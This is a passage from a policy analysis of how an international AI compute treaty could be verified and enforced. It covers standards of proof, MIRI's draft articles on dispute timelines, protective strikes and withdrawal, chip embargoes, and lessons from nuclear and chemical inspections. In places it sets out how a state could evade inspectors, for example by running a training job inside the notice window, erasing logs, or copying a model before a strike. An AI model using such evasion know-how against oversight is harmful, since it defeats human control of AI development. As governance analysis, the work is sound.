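| Trade-style panel | A treaty clause, with automatic start | One to three years | Confidentiality rules; can consult experts | Yes, if the appeal body works | Binding once adopted |
| Expert commission | A treaty clause or special agreement | Months; perhaps days with a standing team | Examines records on site | None, unless new evidence appears | Settles facts only |

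A and B can use different bodies for different disputes. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council for political decisions, a scientific commission for advice, an agency to monitor states, and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. A sensible division would send disputed runs to the expert commission, questions about the meaning of the text to a standing panel whose reports take effect by reverse consensus, and claims for damage to arbitration. If B refuses access, a single on-call judge should rule within hours, and B should have to admit the inspectors while it challenges an order to let them in.

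The MIRI draft gives nearly all of this to its Executive Council. It lets a division of the Secretariat interpret the limits on research, but assigns no one in particular to interpret "a training run". The Council can also change technical definitions by majority vote, so it could redefine the term halfway through B's case and make a run illegal after it had finished. The agreement should apply a new definition only to runs that start after the definition is adopted.

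### How certain the deciders must be

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. Courts normally place it on the state that makes the claim. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that the duty to take precautions shifted the burden to Uruguay. The judges rejected this but said Uruguay should cooperate in providing evidence.

That rule puts A at a disadvantage, because B controls the building and all its records. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had to prove that Albania knew about mines in Albanian waters. Because British officials couldn't investigate freely there, the court let Britain rely more on indirect evidence, and ruled in its favour. A's indirect evidence might be the building's power line, the deliveries of chips and the heat from the roof.

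Under the IAEA's agreements, the Board can act without proof of diversion if its inspectors can't rule it out, so a state that hides its records won't necessarily benefit from the resulting uncertainty. An AI agreement should keep "unable to verify" separate from "in violation". A finding of "unable to verify" would justify more inspections or a pause, even if the state had an innocent reason for secrecy, without accusing it of cheating.

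The standard of proof is how certain the deciders must be before they rule against B. For grave charges such as genocide, the International Court of Justice has required evidence that is "fully conclusive". Other tribunals have asked for clear and convincing evidence, or just that the claim be more likely true than not. Judges rarely express these standards as numbers, but the reasoning behind them is fairly simple. Let $q$ be the probability that B broke the rule, $C_F$ the cost of wrongly condemning it and $C_M$ the cost of wrongly clearing it. Condemning B does less expected harm when $qC_M$ is greater than $(1-q)C_F$, or

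$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

Suppose that an unnecessary inspection does a quarter as much harm as missing a violation. Inspectors should then go in once the probability of a violation exceeds 20%. If a false public verdict with sanctions does nine times as much harm as wrongly clearing a violator, the deciders should wait until the probability reaches 90%. After the single alarm in the earlier example, B was about 48% likely to be guilty, which justifies an inspection but not a verdict. Two independent alarms raise the probability to 94%, which justifies both.

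Negotiators will disagree about the costs. A government that believes a secret training run could kill everyone will set $C_M$ so high that it would find a violation on suspicion alone, while one that mainly fears a pretext for sabotage will set it low and require strong evidence. They may find it easier to agree on progressively stricter standards of proof: reasonable suspicion for an inspection, more likely than not for a temporary pause, and clear and convincing evidence for a finding of violation.

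### A week under Article XI

Suppose A uses the dispute procedure in Article XI of the MIRI draft. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it notifies B, the Director-General and the Council that it suspects a secret run in the hall. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice, until 9 p.m. on Tuesday, and five days to provide clarification, until 9 a.m. on Saturday. (If the five days start only when B acknowledges the notice, it has until Sunday evening.) B replies that it uses the chips to forecast the weather. A doesn't believe B and asks the Council for a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the vote, but say the Council takes 24 hours. B then has 24 hours to grant access, so the inspectors enter at 9 a.m. the following Monday.

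Seven days is extremely fast for international law, and it would be fast enough under the example's limit of $10^{26}$ operations, which the hall's 20,000 chips need almost five months to reach. But the chips need only about 35 hours to reach the draft's own limit of $10^{24}$, so B could start the run when A's notice arrived and finish it before the deadline to acknowledge the notice.

The notice also gives B warning. Officials may watch the site only once the agency has called the inspection, so B could spend six days removing chips and erasing logs unobserved. A should therefore skip Article XI and ask the Council directly for an inspection, which Article X allows. If the vote again took a day, inspectors would enter after two days. That would be too late to stop a 35-hour run, but they would have a better chance of finding the evidence. Article XI is better suited to disputes in which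 B has nothing to destroy, such as those over the meaning of a definition.

No court is nearly this fast. *Pulp Mills* took 1,447 days from application to judgment and *Whaling* took 1,400, and Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for the WTO's report on its dispute with Russia. In the time either court case took, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete nearly 500 runs of $10^{24}$ operations, one after another.

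Provisional measures, temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the final decision, partly solve this problem. The International Court of Justice can grant them if it probably has jurisdiction, the claimed rights are plausible, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding. In 1999 it took about a day to rule on Germany's request to delay an execution in Arizona, and in 2022 it took 18 days after Ukraine applied to order Russia to suspend its military operations there. A quick refusal can matter as much as an order. In July 2006 the court declined to halt construction of the mill in Uruguay. The mill opened in November 2007, and in its 2010 judgment the court saw no reason to order its removal.

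An AI model is harder to undo than a mill, because B can copy it. The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off chips in declared clusters if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. But under Article XI, the Council acts on an undeclared hall only after it finds a violation. Negotiators could close this gap by letting an on-call judge order B to stop the chips and preserve the logs for seven days while the inspectors work.

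Such an order would cost little compared with the risk. If an hour of one chip's time is worth $2, a week without the hall's 20,000 chips costs B about $6.7 million. The agency could reimburse B if it cleared B, which would make B less likely to resist and the judge less hesitant to act on incomplete evidence. But the order would need a check that the chips had stopped, such as a reading from the power line, because B's promise to switch them off would be no easier to verify than its original promise not to train.

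## Deciding what follows a finding of violation

If the experts find that the second run in B's hall continued the first, and a panel rules that the two were a single run above the limit, B has a model it had no right to train. Other states can then try to undo the violation or punish B for it, but few responses do both.

| Response | Who decides | Speed | Would it deter a state that expects a decisive gain? |
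|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, such as a late declaration or deletion of the model | The inspectorate asks and B complies | Days | No; B can keep a copy |
| Extra monitoring | The council | Days or weeks | Hardly, but a second violation becomes riskier |
| Loss of votes or benefits | The council or all members | At once after a vote | No |
| Chip embargo | States that export chips | Months or years | Only if B needs many more chips |
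| Authorised trade retaliation | A panel, then A | Often two years or more | Hardly, if the harm to A caps it |
| Surrender of hardware | The council orders it and B complies | Weeks | Perhaps, if B loses far more than one hall |
| Force | Under MIRI's drafts, any member | Hours or days | Perhaps, at the risk of war |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets its Executive Council recommend force, besides the penalties already mentioned. The draft's list leaves out the loss of votes, but isn't exhaustive. The mild responses are useful because many violations will be mistakes, such as a run that a company forgot to declare. If every violation carried a severe penalty, the Council would hesitate to find that one had occurred.

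Deliberate cheating is harder to deter. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be at least as large as B's gain from a successful violation. Losing the 20,000 chips in its hall would cost B about $625 million at 2025 prices. A government that expects a decisive lead would gladly risk that. If B owns a million chips, it would also keep 98% of them.

### Referral to the Security Council

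When the IAEA's Board reports a state to the UN Security Council, the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member if at least nine of its 15 members vote for them and no permanent member vetoes them.

The Board reported Iran in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and imposed a series of sanctions when it didn't. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to three, because it had kept inspectors out of sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Russia and China voted against, and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was therefore unlikely to act. The referral itself was slow. The Board had found Iran in breach 15 months earlier, in June 2025, according to a four-government statement in Israel National News' *Iran's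 enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

Referral to the UN Security Council would work even less well for AI, because the United States and China, the two states that matter most, each have a veto. The UN Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain doesn't apply to votes on sanctions, so either could block sanctions against itself. An AI agency could still use referral against a state that no permanent member wants to protect.

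### Retaliation limited to the harm

The World Trade Organization avoids this problem by applying reverse consensus to retaliation as well as to panel reports. A state that loses a case first gets a reasonable period to change its policy, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't comply, the two sides discuss compensation. If they can't agree, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The loser can challenge the amount before arbitrators, who must keep it equivalent to the trade the winner is losing. In a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed it $21 million.

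This cap stops the winner from using a small breach to justify a trade war, but it makes retaliation a weak deterrent. Arbitrators generally don't count harm from before the deadline to comply, so a state can profit from a violation for years. Even if the penalty equaled all the harm, B would lose only half that amount on average if inspectors caught it half the time. The penalty would have to be twice the harm to make up for this.

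A secret training run may also cause no measurable harm before someone uses the model, however much danger it creates, so A and B could base the penalty on the size of the run. For example, they could require B to leave chips idle for ten times as many chip-days as the violation used. The hall's 20,000 chips ran for 180 days, so B would have to leave 100,000 chips idle for about a year. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, since idle chips draw little power.

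### Sanctions that return automatically

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal designed a way to restore sanctions, known as snapback, that Russia and China couldn't veto. Mishra (2025) sets out the steps in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. A participant in the deal first notifies the Security Council of a significant breach. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically. Because the vote is on continuing the relief, a permanent member can use its veto to end the relief but not to block the sanctions.

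France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025 to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The three countries didn't think Iran took the offer seriously. On 19 September, four members of the UN Security Council voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

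Russia and China deny that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. In the Security Council, Russia argued that Britain, France and Germany had skipped the dispute procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal and had broken the deal themselves. Both Russia and China also point out that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018.

Their objections had practical effects because monitoring the sanctions depends on a committee and a panel of experts. In September 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that the committee hadn't met in the year since its revival. It had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although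 11 members voted for it. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every state. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* suggests that Western governments could form their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024.

Snapback thus formally restored the sanctions, but its opponents could still obstruct enforcement. An AI agreement could prevent this by naming a default chair in advance and keeping the experts in office until the council votes to dismiss them. It would also need a penalty that can take effect automatically. For instance, B's licences to import chips could lapse 14 days after a finding of violation unless the council voted to renew them.

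A and B should change two other features of the Iranian version. Britain's ambassador argued that a notice from one participant was enough to start the process. If A could punish B just by accusing it, B would be foolish to sign, so an AI snapback should start only after independent experts have made a finding. The right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025, which gave the Europeans a reason to use it before then even if they would have preferred to keep talking. An AI agreement should keep snapback available for as long as its limits last.

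### MIRI's protective actions

Sanctions can't stop a run that B's hall could finish in a day and a half. MIRI would therefore allow much more drastic measures under Article XII, which is nearly identical in both of its drafts. If a member has "credible evidence" that any state or group is developing superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to, the member may take "protective actions". It could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The target doesn't have to be a member of the treaty.

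The attacker must try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in an emergency. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it may wait until after the attack to publish them if security requires. Other members promise not to retaliate.

The Executive Council reviews every action, but may do so after a strike has taken place. A majority could condemn the strike under the book's draft, but the Council acts by consensus under the November 2025 agreement, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against its own strike.

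Scher and colleagues include this article because they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that governments that understood this would be willing to use force regardless of any treaty. They expect an explicit threat to deter more effectively, and they want written limits on how states carry it out. The threat is aimed at leaders who wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Most sanctions wouldn't deter such leaders, because the expected gain is too large, but an attack could destroy the project before they gain anything. Scher and colleagues also hope the short deadlines for settling disputes would persuade members to wait for a ruling.

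The article appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. But training a model is not an attack, and the danger it creates may be years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

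MIRI's supporters could answer that if a project might kill everyone, the last chance to stop it may come long before an attack is imminent. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but only for those who accept that the danger is that great. A treaty among some states can't make the change on its own, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Members might claim to have consented in advance to strikes on their own territory, but it is doubtful that such consent would be valid. States outside the treaty would not have consented to strikes at all.

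False alarms make the article more dangerous. The drafts don't define credible evidence. In the earlier example, B was still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty after one alarm. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Some American officials later doubted the evidence. An attacker would have even less time to check its evidence about an AI project, because bombing the chips would do little good once B had copied the finished model.

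A government could also use a suspected training run as a pretext to cripple a rival's industry. The rules against annexation and regime change would make some abuses easier to recognize. They wouldn't help much if the attacker wanted to destroy the data centres for commercial or military advantage, since the article permits destroying them.

Force can also end inspections. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors haven't visited the bombed sites since. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in November 2026 the agency still couldn't rule out diversion. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which France's ambassador to the UN called enough for about ten nuclear devices. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until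 US military threat removed* reports that Iran refuses to readmit inspectors while it is under threat. This may partly be an excuse, since Iran had restricted inspections before the war, but the bombing made the excuse much more plausible. If inspections of AI ended in the same way, copies of a model would be far easier to hide than uranium.

A and B would do better to leave Article XII out. Neither could credibly promise to do nothing if the other bombed its data centres, and governments can threaten sabotage without a treaty. If A and B want to allow the seizure of chips in a third country, they should at least require an independent judge to approve it first.

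### Leaving the agreement

B could also try to escape a penalty by withdrawing. Under Article XV of both MIRI drafts, a state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must put all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or permanently disable them. It could still face protective actions after leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware rule goes beyond the precedents they found.

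A state that is leaving in order to train a forbidden model has little reason to give up its chips first. If it expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice, B's hall alone could perform about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations before the year was over. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT showed how little a notice period may achieve. North Korea announced the withdrawal in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had only one day left to wait.

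Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them. Expiring licences look better than switches, because they would give the two governments weeks to settle a dispute. Either system would still let one country disable much of the other's economy, and a hacker might learn to do the same.

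The collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows what can happen when nobody has the authority to rule on an alleged breach. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its joint commission could only discuss the accusations. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned. Russia said it wouldn't deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it dropped this restraint in 2025.

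Ending the treaty punished Russia only if it valued the limits on American missiles more than its own new missile. Washington had another reason to leave, since China wasn't a party and had built many missiles of this kind. A neutral finding might therefore not have saved the treaty, but it would have made it harder for both governments to blame each other for its end. In an AI agreement, withdrawal would be a similarly weak response to cheating, because it would free B to do openly what it had been doing in secret.

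### How long chips will give leverage

A chip embargo is less dangerous than force and harder to ignore than a lost vote. AI chip supply still passes through the few companies that MIRI names, so a handful of governments could cut off most of it. From the start, MIRI's drafts would normally bar AI chip sales to states outside the agreement. Even members would need approval to buy chip-making machines, and the inspectorate would consider how likely the buyer was to withdraw.

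An embargo doesn't affect the chips a state already has. If B owns a million chips and adds 500,000 a year, 400,000 of them imported, a year under embargo leaves it with 1.1 million chips instead of 1.5 million, or 27% fewer. That is a serious loss for an industry that needs to grow, but B needs only 30,000 chips to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about three months. If B learns to make 400,000 of the 500,000 chips itself, the same embargo leaves it with only 7% fewer.

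The embargo is also one-sided, because the United States and its partners control most of the supply chain and China could hardly use it against them. China does have some leverage, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. It restricted exports of several of them in 2025. A fair agreement would have to specify penalties of similar weight for both sides.

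Using the leverage also weakens it, because a country that fears losing its supply will pay to build its own factories, even inefficient ones. American export controls have given China a strong reason to do this since 2022. MIRI would slow the process by banning research into better chips and stopping production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. China would have to agree to both rules, and it will have less reason to agree as its own chips improve. Washington could offer a guaranteed supply of chips in return for inspectors in Chinese factories, but it should make the offer while China still needs the chips.

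## Judging by precedent: what inspectorates have achieved

The penalties in an AI agreement would rest on an inspectorate's findings, and the best evidence of how good such findings are comes from weapons inspections. Inspectors can report correctly what a state has done, the state can change its behaviour, and other states can respond, but one of these results can happen without the others. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The report was right and Iraq had given up the programme, but the United States invaded two weeks later.

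### Iraq before and after 1991

Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration, in which everything is as described, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Before 1991 the agency mostly checked that declarations were correct. Iraq had declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors came about twice a year, counted it and found it all there. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, some of them at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter.

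After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere. A defector told American officials that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use large magnets. American engineers had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and Western analysts had assumed that nobody would bother with them again. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a base near Fallujah and fired warning shots while trucks drove the machines away, but the inspectors photographed the trucks. Over the next few years the IAEA removed Iraq's weapon-usable uranium and destroyed its secret plants. American-led investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

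The same agency thus did badly in Iraq under one set of powers and well under another. This is about the closest thing to an experiment in the record, although the second period also brought sanctions, foreign intelligence and the threat of more bombing. Other states have accepted only some of the powers that worked in Iraq. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, lets inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, but not everywhere. An AI inspectorate that could enter only declared data centres would be in roughly the same position as the IAEA in 1990, and B could put its secret run in an undeclared building next door.

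### North Korea's plutonium and its tests

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, once, in 1990. The inspectors could check the date because one form of plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. If the plutonium starts clean, the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 after $t$ years is about

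$$2^{t/14.3}-1,$$

or 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single separation in 1990 should have given a single age. The samples instead pointed to at least three separations in different years, so North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The samples could not show how much more. American satellite pictures then revealed two places that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and North Korea refused to let the inspectors see them.

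The finding was accurate and led to a deal. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and inspectors watched the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. Eight years without new plutonium was a substantial gain. But North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium during that time, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

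The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The organisation preparing for it nonetheless runs about 300 stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which released less energy than a thousand tons of TNT. Shock waves show only that something exploded, so the stations also look for radioactive gas, which proves that the explosion was nuclear. A Canadian station detected radioactive xenon two weeks after the 2006 test, and a Japanese station did so 55 days after the February 2013 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test.

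The nuclear test monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests, but that record shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 39% of such tests. North Korea also announced its tests, so it was hardly trying to hide them. The UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each test, but North Korea went on testing for eleven years. The network could detect explosions across a border without anyone's permission. An AI inspectorate could not do the same for training runs, because they send out no signal that stations abroad could pick up.

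### Iran, from near-daily inspections to almost none

Others found Iran's undeclared enrichment plants before the IAEA did, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with uncovering them. An exiled Iranian opposition group publicly identified the plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors first went there the following February. The inspectors then gathered evidence that the group couldn't. They found particles of enriched uranium that contradicted Iran's account, and by November 2003 they had established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Western intelligence services found a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, and Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before three Western leaders announced it.

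Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003, and American intelligence judged in 2007 that it had stopped designing a weapon at about the same time. The inspectors' findings may have caused this, but the recent American invasion of Iraq may have too. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal.

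*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes from Iran's case that inspectors can identify a violation decades before any consequences follow. This overstates the delay before sanctions, which the Security Council first imposed in 2006, but is fair about their effect on Iran's ability to build a bomb.

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA had reported "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in.

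The agency has since lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that shows that material counted earlier is still there. It last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. Iran stored it as a compound, uranium hexafluoride. The agency assumes that a state could turn such a compound into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months. The Business Times reports that inspectors don't know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is.

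They also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the following day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to almost all the sites that had not been bombed. But by the time the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, addressed the Security Council, they had access only to the power plant at Bushehr, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

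Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks. The IAEA didn't ask anyone to bomb Iran, and Israel had its own reasons. But each round of attacks followed an IAEA finding. The next state deciding whether to admit inspectors will have noticed this, so an accurate finding can leave an inspectorate unable to make more.

### What Syria gave up and what it kept

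Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, and an American threat of airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships carried the chemicals away during a civil war, and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals and all 27 facilities have been destroyed. This was probably the largest physical result any inspectorate has achieved in a hostile country.

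But the government of Bashar al-Assad kept some of its weapons. Its forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the United States responded with airstrikes, as it did again after the attack on Douma a year later (Arms Control Today, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights.

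For more than a decade the OPCW reported that it couldn't consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. It listed 26 unresolved issues and had closed only seven by May 2026. Its doubts, which Russia attributed to bias, turned out to be right after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into undeclared sites, and in May 2026 they found dozens of chemical munitions. Syrian officials counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 munitions similar to those used at Ghouta (Karabacak, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, its first such confirmation in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November its team found what it believes to be production or weapons equipment.

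Russia's delegate still called for a "depoliticised" examination, according to Eurasia Review's *Syria*, and Syria's new government has an interest in blaming the old one. But the OPCW's own inspectors found the munitions, which fit what the organisation had suspected for years.

Inspection is slow even when the host cooperates. The OPCW visited just over 20 places in Syria between March 2025 and May 2026, and it suspects more than 100 beyond the 26 that Syria declared. At that pace, visiting another 100 would take nearly six years. Some evidence is already gone. According to The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation*, Syria reported finding 75 old cylinders at an abandoned military site, but someone had cut them up for scrap before anyone secured them.

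If B's declaration has gaps, an AI inspectorate can likewise report them honestly for years without finding what is missing. In Syria the government changed, but A can't plan on that happening in B.

### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials didn't believe this, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that defectors exposed the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 20 years after the convention opened for signature.

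*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from cases like these that verification is essential, but the cases support that conclusion less strongly than it suggests. Iran hid its nuclear work for 18 years while under inspection, nearly as long as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program without inspections. The clearest difference was how soon outsiders could investigate after the first tip. Inspectors were inside Natanz within six months, whereas independent scientists waited 13 years to investigate in Sverdlovsk. Inspectors also force a cheater to build a second, secret plant, because they are watching the first.

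Biology is also harder to inspect. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) mentions that negotiators even considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can grow germs. Yet UNSCOM made progress in Iraq by tracing purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Under questioning, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons, a month before the defection that exposed most of the programme. An AI inspectorate could trace chip sales in the same way.

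| Case | Accurate finding | Changed behaviour | Response by other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq to 1990 | On declared fuel only | No | None based on inspections |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Yes, in the end | Gave up its weapons programmes | Sanctions, then an invasion that ignored the finding |
| North Korea's plutonium | Yes, but not the amount | Froze production for eight years | A deal with the United States |
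| North Korea's tests | All six | No | Sanctions after each |
| Iran, 2003–2018 | Yes, after tips from others | Suspended and later limited enrichment | Sanctions, then a deal |
| Iran since June 2025 | Only that it can't verify | Shut inspectors out of most sites | Bombing and a referral to the Security Council |
| Syria under Assad | Yes, but not where the rest was | Gave up most of its stock | Airstrikes and a suspended vote |
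| Soviet germ weapons | No inspectorate to make one | Not until defectors talked | Protests, then talks |

The record in the first column is much better than in the second. It is hard to credit inspectors with everything in the second column, because Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013 gave in under the threat of force.

These are the famous cases, and people seldom write about inspections where nothing went wrong. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The country had just accepted the Additional Protocol, so inspectors might soon have discovered the experiment themselves. Nobody knows how many other secret experiments the prospect of inspection has prevented.

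### What happens on average

Statistical studies can include the quiet cases too, but they are prone to selection effects. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a nuclear bomb. All 80 states that don't want one join a treaty against it, as do 10 of the 20 that do. If the treaty has no effect, 11% of its members will pursue a bomb, compared with 100% of the states outside it. The treaty will look very successful only because of which states joined.

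Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this in the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their data recorded, for each state and year, whether the state belonged to the treaty and whether it was pursuing nuclear weapons. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments. When they compared members with similarly inclined non-members, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

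Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains states, but a government may secretly want a bomb even if its record on other treaties doesn't show it. Only about 20 states have ever seriously pursued a bomb, so reclassifying a few cases could change the estimate. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested many of the causes proposed in earlier statistical studies and found that they explained and predicted the spread of nuclear weapons poorly. Fuhrmann and Lupu also can't determine how much of the effect comes from inspections, because members also made a promise, gained access to civilian nuclear technology and in many cases had an American ally to protect them.

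Political scientists had already had this argument about an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted the rule mostly kept it. Von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that signed were already likely to comply, and that most of the apparent effect vanished once she allowed for this. Simmons and Hopkins answered the same year by matching signatories with similar non-signatories, and still found an effect. The answer depended on how they accounted for what governments had wanted beforehand, which nobody can observe directly.

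A much broader study, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), is less encouraging. It gathered 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, including security and human rights, enforcement clauses were the only feature negotiators control that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

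That supports attaching a penalty to an AI inspectorate's findings, but not very strongly. Governments may accept enforcement clauses mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. They may also insist on them where cheating is most tempting, which would have the opposite effect. An average across fields is also a poor guide to a particular treaty. The Montreal Protocol does fit the pattern, since it succeeded and restricts trade with states that stay out. But no treaty in the sample limited something as valuable to its members as frontier AI may be to A and B.

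### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools the IAEA uses, and judged whether it was technically, institutionally and politically feasible and how soon it could be ready. Of the three she discusses in detail, she rates a public database of open sources highest. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, ranks them by relevance and passes them to analysts, who correct the mistakes. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without asking any government. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible and confidential hardware inventories lowest.

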